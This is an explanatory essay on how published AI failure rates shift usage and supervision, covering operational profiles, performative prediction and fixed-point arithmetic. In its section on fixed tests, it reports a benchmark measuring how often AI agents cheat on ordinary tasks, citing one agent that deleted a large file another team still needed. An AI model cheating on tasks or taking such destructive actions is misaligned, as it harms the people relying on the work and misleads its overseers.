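# How published AI reliability figures change the use they describe

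## What a reliability figure measures and how publishing it can change use

A reliability figure is a published number for how often a system fails, succeeds or causes harm. It may be the share of tasks failed, the number of crashes per million miles, or the share of test runs in which an AI agent broke a rule. Developers, regulators and outside testers publish these figures to help people decide whether to use a system, and for what. But people who act on a figure may change the conditions it described. If a low failure rate persuades a firm to give its AI system harder tasks, or to check the output less, failures can become more frequent even though the system hasn't changed. A forecast or figure whose publication changes the thing it describes is called *performative*.

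### The overall rate as a weighted average

Engineers define reliability relative to use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as the probability that a system will provide the required service without failure during future use under stated conditions. The conditions matter because an unchanged program fails when an input triggers one of its faults, not because it wears out, so how often it fails depends on how often users send such inputs. The paper cites a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced on average once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing one fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many as removing a hundred of those rare faults.

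John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, called the pattern of use the "operational profile". In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) defined it as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. The idea goes back to a 1987 book that Musa wrote with two colleagues. Musa (1996) explained in *The Operational Profile* that its purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that the measured reliability would reflect that realism. Musa (1999) gave the example of a telephone service in which answered voice calls without a pager made up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%.

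Call each kind of task or setting a context, and the share of all use that falls in each context the usage mix. The overall failure rate *R* is then

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

where $r_k$ is the failure rate within context *k* (the per-context rate), $w_k$ is that context's share of use, and the shares add up to one. Current work on language models keeps this structure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with teams of AI agents, assesses failure separately in each context, then combines the results using shares estimated from a usage log. It treats those shares as uncertain too, within an interval that narrows as the log grows.

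A system's overall reliability can depend as much on the mix of questions it receives as on its accuracy on each kind. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the operational profile, a description of that mix, to language models. In its evaluation, Zhao reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resembled the easier set nine times in ten would get about 87% correct answers, and someone with the opposite mix would get about 59%. The mixes in the evaluation were also illustrative, not measured. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example, a program for classifying faces as male or female that was right 90% of the time overall but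 wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Burnell and colleagues note that its accuracy would be much higher if it were tested only on light-skinned faces.

A hypothetical system fails on 1% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 5% of its tasks are hard, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. If 32.75% are hard, the overall rate rises to about 3.95%, even though the failure rate for each type of task is unchanged.

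| Use of the system | Tasks | Hard tasks | Overall failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of measurement | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1.45% | 14,500 |
| Twice the use, all extra tasks routine | 2,000,000 | 2.5% | 1.23% | 24,500 |
| Harder mix, same amount of use | 1,000,000 | 32.75% | 3.95% | 39,475 |
| Harder mix, twice the use | 2,000,000 | 32.75% | 3.95% | 78,950 |

Every percentage point of use that moves from routine to hard tasks adds 0.09 points to the overall rate, a hundredth of the gap between the two per-context rates. If the gap were zero, changing the mix would not affect the overall rate. A reader who sees only "1.45%" cannot tell how wide the gap is, and so cannot tell how much the rate depends on the mix. The table also shows that adding a million routine tasks lowers the overall rate, even though 10,000 more tasks go wrong.

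### Exposure and the denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Musa and Ackerman measured exposure in processor time, because "a piece of software that is never executed never fails", and suggested building usage meters into products so that customers could report usage along with failures. Much of the public evidence on AI failures includes no measure of exposure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving AI agents, 121 of them rated severe. To calculate a rate from these reports, one would need to know how many tasks agents carried out over the same period and what share of bad experiences people post about.

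Without that information, a rising count has several possible explanations. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, observe that a system with more users, more miles or harder surroundings has more opportunities to fail, so a raw count reflects the scale and conditions of use as well as the system's behaviour. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use incident reports that lack a denominator to classify causes of failure, but decline to state rates from them.

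A reliability figure also depends on the unit it counts. Zhao contrasts a single prompt and response with a whole billing dispute, which may take several turns to resolve. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of steps, independently, and one failed step spoils the job. A ten-step job then fails about 10% of the time and a fifty-step job about 39%. If users gain confidence and move from ten-step to fifty-step jobs, the failure rate per step stays at 1%, but the failure rate per job, which is what they care about, roughly quadruples.

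### How a published figure can undermine itself

A developer or tester counts an AI system's failures under one mix of uses and one level of checking, and gets a figure that is correct for those conditions. Whoever publishes the figure usually gives a single number and puts the conditions in the small print or leaves them out. The figure can change use only if readers believe it and think it applies to their own work. Some of them then use the system more, give it different tasks, or check its results less closely. If the failure rate is different under the new pattern of use, the published figure is no longer accurate.

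Any of these steps can fail. Readers may never see the figure, may distrust it, or may have no harder work to give the system. They may also use the system for more of the same routine tasks, which in the example above lowers the overall failure rate. Conversely, if a high published failure rate leads users to stop giving the system difficult work, its actual rate can fall below the published one. How strongly people respond determines whether repeated measurement and publication settle on a fixed point, which is a figure that remains correct after people have responded to it.

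Press coverage shows how published figures can shape beliefs about AI models. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks". Within a week, the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described the best-scoring models as cheating less on "complex tasks", and the article quoted the view that cheating when little is at stake points to worse when the stakes are higher. That view may well be right as a warning about models with bad scores. But a reader can just as easily infer from a good score on small tasks that a model can be trusted on large ones, and the test gives much less support for that. None of this coverage is evidence that anybody changed how they use a model.

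In 1995 Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, warned that a software system's certified reliability level stops holding when usage changes, which might happen slowly or "perhaps quickly due to for example marketing". Wohlin expected the old figure to be too optimistic, because testers concentrate on the parts of a program they expect to be used most, leaving more faults in the parts users move to. In a small invented example, a telephone system meets its requirement of 50 time units between failures after testers have found and corrected seven faults, with an estimated eight left. Under a new usage profile, six of the seven simulated intervals between failures are 30 units or less. Wohlin did not discuss the certificate as a cause of the change in usage, but it could become one if it appeared in the marketing.

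*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculates the size of this effect for a toy program with two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, and users later split their runs evenly, the upper bound on the failure probability rises about 17-fold. If testers split their runs evenly and users later shift to 99% and 1%, the bound does not change. These are worst-case bounds under simplifying assumptions, such as faults spread evenly over lines of code, so the actual failure rate need not rise by nearly 17-fold. The example shows that the damage from a shift in use depends on how thoroughly testers covered the parts of the program that users move to.

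### Harder work and weaker checking

Publishing a reliability figure can raise the rate of harm in two separate ways. It can change the usage mix, as in the worked example, and it can reduce supervision, the checking by people that catches failures before they do harm. If a lawyer who once looked up every citation in an AI draft now looks up one in five, more false citations can get through even though the system's work is no harder.

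Supervision enters the formula as one more factor. If people catch a share $c_k$ of the failures in context *k*, the rate of failures that get through is

$$H = w_1 r_1 (1 - c_1) + \dots + w_K r_K (1 - c_K)$$

Suppose that users of the made-up system catch 80% of failures in both contexts at the time of measurement. Since 1.45% of tasks fail, uncaught failures affect 0.29% of tasks. If reassured users then catch only half of failures, that rate rises to 0.73% with the mix of tasks unchanged. With the harder mix, it rises to 1.97%, nearly seven times the original. If use also doubles, the number of uncaught failures grows from 2,900 to about 39,500.

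How a change in use can affect a reliability figure depends on what the figure counts. When people stop checking a model's answers, the number of wrong answers stays the same, but harm to customers or patients rises. Zhao notes that the accuracy of responses cannot by itself establish the reliability of a workflow that includes human review. Reporting a figure separately for each context protects against a change in the mix of contexts but not against careless checking, because the share of errors people catch can fall in every context at once.

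The channels may also compound each other. Zhao describes experiments with several families of language models in which human participants overlooked some errors, particularly on difficult questions. Models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. If that pattern is general, users who move to harder tasks face more failures and catch a smaller share of them, even if they check as diligently as before.

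### Fixed tests and field records

Some reliability figures come from a fixed set of test tasks and others from records of real use, and the feedback affects them differently.

Gray Swan's cheating test is of the fixed kind. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

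Changes in how people use GPT-6.2 Astra next year cannot alter the 0.8%. The average counts each of the 25 scenarios equally, however common that kind of work is in practice. Burnell and colleagues point out that a simple average of this sort treats every task as equally important without anyone having argued for it. In a hypothetical case, the agent could cheat in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and the mean would still be 0.8%. A firm that used the agent mostly for that one kind of task would then see cheating in about 20% of runs, even though the published score would still be correct for the test. When use changes, the score can therefore stop representing it, if it ever did, and rerunning the same test will not reveal that.

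A figure from the field has the opposite weakness. It follows use automatically, since its weights are the actual shares of tasks or, as with Waymo's driverless cars, of miles, so a change in it can have more than one explanation. If the made-up system's field rate falls from 3.95% to 1.45%, its developer may have cut errors on hard tasks by three-quarters, or its users may have gone back to routine work after bad results. Similarly, a change in any figure that counts harm may reflect a change in supervision. A field figure also always describes a period that has ended, so it can be out of date if readers respond to it quickly.

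The two kinds of figure should agree when the test resembles use. Musa and Ackerman stated that if testers draw cases at random according to the operational profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate later seen in the field. The rates agree only as long as the profile stays the same.

### Gaming, updates and drift

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In AI testing, this usually means that developers, deliberately or not, raise scores without raising the ability the test was meant to capture. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe two ways this happens, through safety tests that are easily gamed and through training on data similar to the test. In both cases, the score is already misleading when it is published. Feedback from publication is a different problem, because even an honest, accurate figure can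 become wrong later if people believe it. The two problems need different remedies. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which guards against inflated scores but doesn't affect what users do after reading them.

In the formula, a system update changes the per-context rates, while the feedback changes the usage mix and the share of failures that people catch. Zhao distinguishes changes to the service (including new model weights, prompts and search tools), changes in how people use it, and changes in how assessors judge failure. Each can invalidate a different part of the evidence. Pan and colleagues say that evidence of reliability expires whenever the model, its document collection or its tools change, but a figure can also expire while all of those stay the same.

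Ordinary drift in use is the hardest thing to distinguish from the effect of publishing a reliability figure. Customers arrive from a new industry, users ask harder questions in the month before a tax deadline, or a firm adds a service. The mix of uses shifts and the old figure no longer holds, just as it would if publication had caused the shift, and a usage log would look identical in both cases. The difference is whether use would have changed if nobody had published the figure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a related point about scores used to allocate opportunities. It argues that claims about what happens when institutions act on a prediction, including how people respond, need their own evidence beyond evidence that the prediction is accurate. For AI systems, the possible causes also tend to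 coincide, since a developer often releases a new model, its test scores and an advertising campaign in the same week. Any of these could cause a later rise in failures, and only a comparison between people who saw the figure and similar people who did not can isolate the figure's effect.

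## Performative prediction theory applied to a published failure rate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and so change the outcome. A forecaster could allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and the corrections seemed endless. The same problem could arise with a published failure rate. If publishing 1.45% raises the rate to 3.95%, publishing 3.95% may change it again.

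### Public forecasts that come true

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered forecasts of a commodity's price, which can change how much suppliers bring to market. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. Both papers concluded that a forecast can be public, change what people do, and still come true. The main condition is that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, without jumps.

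Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, restate the argument with a response function. For a failure rate, let *p* be the published figure and *R(p)* the overall failure rate that follows once people have reacted to it. A correct public figure is a fixed point, a value *p\** for which

$$R(p^*) = p^*$$

If the publisher announces a failure rate *p* of 0%, the actual rate *R(p)* cannot be lower, so *R(p)* − *p* is zero or positive. If the publisher announces 100%, the actual rate cannot be higher, so the difference is zero or negative. If the difference changes continuously with *p*, it must equal zero for at least one figure from 0% to 100%, and that figure is correct when published.

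The proof holds even if people react strongly to the published figure. It also doesn't require repeated corrections to converge on the answer, since a forecaster who knew *R* could solve the equation and publish the right figure the first time. But *R* is hard to know. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation in it, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster can find. Grunberg and Modigliani were more optimistic, concluding that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions", meaning forecasts that are not published.

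The continuity condition has also drawn objections. In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow wrote that the fixed-point theorem Simon relied on "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". This could matter for a failure rate when one customer supplies a large share of the tasks. Suppose one firm supplies 30% of the tasks for the made-up system that fails on 1% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, while everyone else sends only routine work. The firm sends hard tasks if the published rate is below 3% and routine tasks otherwise. Publishing any figure below 3% then leads to an actual rate of 3.7%, and publishing 3% or more leads to a rate of 1%, so no published figure can be right.

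The difficulty nearly disappears when there are many small customers. If each of a thousand equally large customers has its own threshold, one customer's switch from hard to routine work changes the overall rate by only 0.009 percentage points. There may still be no exactly correct figure, but there is one whose error is too small to measure. Barrow's objection is therefore mathematically sound, but in practice it matters mainly where a few customers account for much of the use.

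Continuity may not be enough to guarantee that a correct public prediction exists in richer settings. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist unless the forecaster based it on a very narrow class of data.

### Stable and optimal predictions

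Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that source with a *distribution map*, written *D(θ)*, which gives the distribution of data that results when an institution deploys a model with parameters *θ*. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

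$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here *Z* is a data point and *ℓ* is the loss, a penalty for error. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from its deployment. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives the same model. Stability is the machine-learning counterpart of the 1954 fixed point.

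"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show how stable and optimal predictions can differ. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the forecaster predicts heads with probability ½ + *θX*. The true probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*, where *ε* sets how strongly the prediction influences the coin. Under squared loss, the stable value of *θ* is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal value is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

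When *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2 and *X* is +1, a forecaster who ignores the feedback predicts heads with probability 70%, and the coin then lands heads 74% of the time. Repeated correction leads to a stable forecast of 75%, which exactly matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the error it introduces, so average squared loss falls from 0.1875 at the stable forecast to 0.1833.

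Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk. A forecaster can learn, by fitting current conditions better, or steer, by moving people into conditions where the loss is smaller. Exaggerating the coin's bias is an example of steering.

### When republishing settles down

Many developers deal with changing data by retraining on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this procedure, which they call repeated risk minimisation, converges. Their answer depends on three quantities:

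- The *sensitivity ε* limits how far the data can move when the model changes. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into another.
- The *smoothness β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.
- The *strong convexity γ* is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

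If *ε* is less than *γ/β*, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the maximum remaining distance to that model by *εβ/γ*. Strong convexity pulls each retrained model towards the best fit for the latest data, while sensitivity limits how far deployment then moves the data. Perdomo and colleagues also showed by counterexample that retraining can fail to converge if any one assumption does not hold. With a loss that is linear in the parameter, and so not strongly convex, the model can alternate between 1 and −1 for ever, however weakly the data respond to deployment.

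For a single published failure rate, the condition becomes much simpler. Score each task as 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds, and penalise the published figure *p* by the squared loss (*y* − *p*)². The figure that minimises this loss on a batch of tasks is the share that failed, so "retraining" just means publishing the latest measured rate. Squared loss has *β* and *γ* both equal to 2, and their ratio is 1. The earth mover's distance between two failure rates is the difference between them, which makes *ε* the steepest slope of the response function. Republishing therefore settles down if

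$$|R'(p)| < 1$$

for every figure that might come up. In words, changing the published figure by one percentage point must always change the resulting rate by less than one point, in either direction.

The made-up system's overall failure rate is 1% plus 0.09 times the hard share, so its first measurement, with 5% of tasks hard, is 1.45%. In the weak response, publishing a rate of *p* changes the hard share to 0.4 − 5*p*, so the slope of the overall rate with respect to *p* is −5 × 0.09, or −0.45. In the strong response, the hard share becomes 0.6 − 15*p* until it reaches zero at a published rate of 4%. The slope is −1.35 below that rate and zero above it.

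| Publication | Weak response: published | Weak response: measured afterwards | Strong response: published | Strong response: measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45% | 3.95% | 1.45% | 4.44% |
| 2 | 3.95% | 2.82% | 4.44% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 2.82% | 3.33% | 1.00% | 5.05% |
| 4 | 3.33% | 3.10% | 5.05% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 3.10% | 3.20% | 1.00% | 5.05% |
| At the fixed point | 3.17% | 3.17% | 2.72% | 2.72% |

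Under the weak response, each error is 0.45 times the size of the previous one and has the opposite sign, so the published failure rate settles near 3.17%, with about 24% of tasks hard. Under the strong response, the rate ends up alternating between 1% and 5.05%. After a low rate is published, users bring so many hard tasks that the next rate is high. They then stop bringing hard tasks, and the rate falls again. Each of these measurements is accurate for the period it covers but badly wrong as a prediction of the next.

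If the publisher had announced 2.72% at the start, the figure would have been correct immediately, because about 19% of tasks would then have been hard. A correct figure can therefore exist even when repeated correction never reaches it. The publisher would also have to choose the first figure accurately, because a small error would grow with each correction. After an announcement of 2.80%, the next measurements would be 2.62%, 2.86% and 2.54%, each 1.35 times as far from 2.72% as the figure before it. After the eleventh publication, no hard tasks would remain and the alternation would have begun.

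Both responses slope downwards because a worse figure discourages people from giving the system hard tasks. A response can also slope upwards if a low figure mainly attracts new routine work, which lowers the overall failure rate and so helps to confirm the figure. With an upward slope below 1, the figure approaches its fixed point without alternating above and below it. Where the slope exceeds 1, there can be several fixed points, and the first published figure determines which one republishing reaches. Two identical systems might then keep different failure rates because one had a better early figure and attracted easier work.

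### Accuracy and harm

A fixed point is accurate, but that doesn't guarantee a good result for the people using the system. Under the weak response, a million tasks at the fixed point produce about 31,700 failures, more than twice the 14,500 there would have been if nobody had published anything and use had stayed the same.

The system also now completes about 217,000 hard tasks, up from 45,000, but fewer routine ones. Whether that is worth the extra failures depends on the value of a hard task and the harm of a failure, both relative to a routine task. If a completed hard task is worth three completed routine tasks, the switch is worthwhile as long as each failure cancels out the benefit of fewer than about 19 completed routine tasks. That may well hold for drafting computer code that somebody will test, but probably not for prescribing drugs. The response function includes neither value,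 so it cannot show whether the switch is worthwhile.

Harm can also rise while the figure stays accurate. If the 3.17% counts failures before anyone checks the output, people can check less and let more failures through without changing the figure.

The theory measures success by prediction loss, which does not account for harm. If the publisher's loss depends only on the difference between the announced rate and the measured one, the fixed point has zero loss and no other figure can do better. If the loss is averaged over individual tasks, as in the biased-coin example, the performatively optimal figure under the weak response is 8%. Announcing 8% drives out all the hard tasks, and the true rate falls to 1%. The announced rate is then eight times the true one, but the squared loss falls from 0.031 to 0.015 because a system that rarely fails is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved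 a limit on how far apart stable and optimal points can be, but in this example the limit is 45 percentage points, which is of little use when the rates are a few per cent.

A publisher who only wanted to minimise failures would also announce 8% or more. The publisher choosing between 3.17% and 8% is therefore choosing between telling readers the truth and frightening them into safer use. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a similar tension in the wider literature between accuracy and the wish to influence outcomes. They report two views distinguished by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the appraisal view, a prediction's effects can be good and may count in its favour. On the mitigation view, forecasters should model people's responses and adjust for them so that the prediction stays accurate. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because a prediction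 shaped by values can lose credibility, and forecasters who always try to cancel a prediction's effects may give up real benefits.

Shading the figure would also take a decision away from readers. A firm with good reviewers and valuable hard tasks might reasonably accept a 10% failure rate on them, but an announcement of 8% for the whole system could deter it. The deterrent also works only while readers believe the figure. If they learn of the shading and start to halve every published figure, an announcement of 8% leads to 20% of tasks being hard and a true rate of 2.8%. Their distrust affects honest publishers too. Under the weak response, halving moves the fixed point of a published figure from 3.17% to 3.76%. A change in the publisher's reputation therefore changes which figure is correct, which is another form of Palacio-Vera's point about belief.

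Publishing the fixed point differs from shading, though the two can look similar. A publisher who has measured 1.45% and announces 3.17% is giving an honest forecast if the announcement labels it as one. The measured 1.45% is an honest description of the past. The publisher misleads readers by presenting the forecast as the measured rate, or the reverse.

### Responses that depend on history

Perdomo and colleagues assumed that a given model always produces the same data, whatever the institution deployed before it. But people's habits often persist after conditions change. A lawyer who stopped checking citations when the published failure rate was 1.45% may not start again when it rises to 3.95%.

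*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the population's response depend on its current state as well as on the new model. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the latest distribution and the newly deployed model and gives the next distribution. An equilibrium is then a distribution that no longer changes while the model stays in place, paired with a model that is the best fit for that distribution.

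Convergence can be harder when the next outcome depends on the last outcome as well as on the forecast. In one of their examples, the outcome is a single number *d*, the forecast is *θ*, and the next outcome is 1 + *εd* + *εθ*. The forecaster uses squared loss and so always sets *θ* to the last outcome, which makes each change in the outcome 2*ε* times the one before. Convergence therefore needs *ε* below ½, where the theory without memory would allow anything below 1. With *ε* at 0.6, the outcome grows without limit, but it would settle at 2.5 if it depended only on the forecast.

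In other cases, the influence of past behaviour can stabilise the failure rate. Brown and colleagues also describe a gradual response, in which a share *δ* of the population's behaviour moves to the new response in each round and the rest stays as it was. If the strong response is gradual in this way, with *δ* at one half, the measured rates after successive publications are 2.95%, 2.68% and 2.73%, and the figure settles at 2.72% instead of swinging between 1% and 5.05%. The gradual response damps the overreaction because the publisher corrects a low figure before readers have fully responded to it.

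Whether a publisher should update quickly or slowly depends on the direction and strength of the response. Brown and colleagues analyse a procedure in which the institution retrains its model only after the population has settled. This takes fewer rounds of retraining in some settings, for instance where several groups learn of a new model at different times. For the strong response, however, waiting would be a mistake, because if everybody fully reacts to each figure before the next one appears, the damping is lost and the alternation returns.

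More recent work allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) replaces the stable model with a stable sequence, one for which no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that arose. The alternation between 1% and 5.05% fails this test because each announcement misses the measured rate by 4.05 points, while a constant 3.03% would have missed the same measurements by about half as much. A publisher could notice this from the records alone, without knowing the response function. But the comparison holds the measurements fixed, and they would have been different if the publisher had announced a constant 3.03%, which would have produced a rate of about 2.3%.

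### Correct predictions without continuity

The proofs of 1954 showed that a correct forecast exists but gave no practical way to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides one, without the earlier requirement that people respond smoothly. Outcomes may depend on the forecast in any way, including with sudden jumps, as long as they stay within a bounded range. The method takes an algorithm designed to stay calibrated against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and runs it for many rounds on real responses. For each new prediction, the final predictor randomly picks one of the forecasting rules from those rounds. Halving the remaining error takes four times as many rounds.

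No single published figure is correct for the large customer with a 3% threshold, but figures chosen at random can be right on average. Suppose the publisher announces 2.99% in 74% of periods and 3% in the rest. The average announcement is about 3%, and so is the average outcome, because the failure rate is 3.7% after the lower figure and 1% after the higher one. These forecasts would pass any test that treats 2.99% and 3% as practically the same number, even though each announcement is wrong about the period that follows it.

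Such a guarantee suits a bank or hospital that makes thousands of individual predictions a day. It is much less useful to a developer that publishes one headline figure a month, because the developer gets only twelve rounds a year, and the system and its users will probably change in that time.

Perdomo also proved that predictions can pass every such test of calibration and still perform as badly as possible. Suppose that an event happens half the time when the forecast is 50%, but always happens when the forecast is 90%. The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared loss of 0.25. The 90% forecast is off by ten points but has a loss of 0.01. In the extreme case that Perdomo constructs, a perfectly calibrated predictor explains none of the variation in outcomes and has the highest performative risk of all the alternatives. Its owner could not detect this from the data,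 because the outcomes match the predictions exactly.

### From a pilot group to all users

Developers usually measure a failure rate on some of their users and publish it to all of them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what a sample can reveal about a population when predictions change the behaviour of the sample, the population or both. In one example, a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco and wants to know how it will do in the whole Bay Area.

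Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the error of a model that an institution trains on a sample and then applies to the population. The limits grow with the share of the sample that changed in response to the predictions, so an institution whose predictions alter more of its sample has a weaker guarantee about the model's error on everyone else. The researchers call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Repeated retraining can loosen the limits further, and if the response to the predictions is strong enough, the limits grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

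In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted and the rest of the population does the opposite. This could happen to a software company if its pilot customers carried on with the same routine work after seeing a failure rate of 1.45%. The company would measure about 1.45% again and conclude that publishing the figure was harmless. A longer pilot with the same customers would only make it more confident in that conclusion. New customers attracted by the figure might then bring hard tasks.

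Rodemann and colleagues conclude that an institution should use the model fitted before any predictions had influenced the sample for the wider population, because that model has the tightest guarantee. The later, distorted samples are still useful because they show how many people respond to the predictions. A publisher of failure rates might likewise keep the first undisturbed measurement of each kind of task, and use later data to learn how the published figure changes the mix of tasks.

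Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, about 3%. They calculated a limit of about 0.30, on a logarithmic scale, on the gap between the model's error on this sample and its error on the original population. Ordinary sampling accounted for about 0.01 of that limit and the response for the other 0.29. The limit is loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale. The records also do not show which changes followed from a prediction, and the researchers present the calculation as an illustration. Still, it shows that even a 3% response can add far more uncertainty to a guarantee than the sampling error that publishers usually report.

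### Where the theory fits badly

Published figures for AI systems differ from the cases this theory covers in several ways, including who receives the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that in performative prediction a model gives each person an individual prediction, whereas the 1954 papers dealt with one central forecast for everybody. A headline failure rate is like the 1954 forecasts in that everyone receives the same figure. The one-dimensional condition on the slope therefore carries over well, but much of the later theory does not apply because it adjusts predictions to each person's features.

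A score on a fixed set of test tasks fits the theory even less well. Publishing the score doesn't change the tasks, so the response function is flat and any correct score is a fixed point. The convergence theorem then holds trivially and implies nothing about the failure rate in use.

**Models change.** The theorems assume that the response function stays the same from one round to the next. Under the weak response, the measured rate comes within a tenth of a percentage point of the fixed point after the fourth publication. If each round takes a month and the developer also replaces the model every month, the rate never gets that close. If an update halves the failure rate on hard tasks from 10% to 5% and users respond to published figures as before, the fixed point moves from 3.17% to 2.17%, and what was learned about the old one no longer applies. If users also trust the new model more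 than the old one at the same published rate, the response function changes too.

**The response function is unknown.** *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) classifies methods by how much an institution knows about its distribution map, which describes how the data change in response to what it deploys. An institution that knows the map well enough to simulate it can try as many rounds as it likes before deploying anything. One that can only observe what follows each deployment has to learn from real users. No publisher of AI failure rates can simulate its readers with any confidence, so publishers are in the second group. A publisher can check fairly easily whether a figure is stable by announcing it, waiting and measuring again. Checking whether it is the best figure is much harder, because that requires knowing what would have followed every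 other announcement.

Measurement error makes the response harder to detect. With 1,000 tasks and a true rate of 3.17%, the standard error is about 0.55 percentage points, which is larger than several of the gaps between successive figures under the weak response. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for retraining on finite samples also has a stricter condition. Sensitivity must be below half of *γ/β*, which for a single failure rate means a slope below ½, and even then the figure is only guaranteed to end up near the fixed point. The weak response, with a slope of 0.45, just meets this condition. In principle, two published figures and the rates that followed are enough to estimate a straight-line response and forecast its fixed point, but only if nothing else changed in between.

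The response function averages the behaviour of everyone who uses the system, weighted by how much they use it. If half of all use comes from readers with the strong response and half from people who ignore published figures and always send 5% hard tasks, the combined slope is −0.675, and republishing converges to a fixed point of 2.34%. At that point, the failure rate is 3.24% for the readers who respond and 1.45% for the others, so the published figure matches the system's overall failure rate but not the rate either group experiences.

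Readers may also respond to each other. Palacio-Vera models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. With enough hermits, as among drivers avoiding a traffic jam, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster does not know how much people will believe it. When everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run, a forecast that people fully believe can make itself true. Firms that adopt an AI system because their competitors have adopted it behave like trackers, so a low published failure rate could lead many more firms to use the system for hard tasks than just those that read the figure. Readers also compare developers, and if a rival publishes a lower rate, they may move their hard tasks to the rival's system. This changes the response to the first developer's figure even if that developer has done nothing.

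## Experiments on how people respond to stated accuracy

Researchers have directly tested whether a good reliability figure makes people accept more of a system's answers, by telling randomly chosen people different things about the same system's accuracy. The evidence is less direct on whether people also apply a figure to work it does not cover, because most of the relevant experiments show people examples of a system's work rather than a published figure.

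### Different figures for the same predictions

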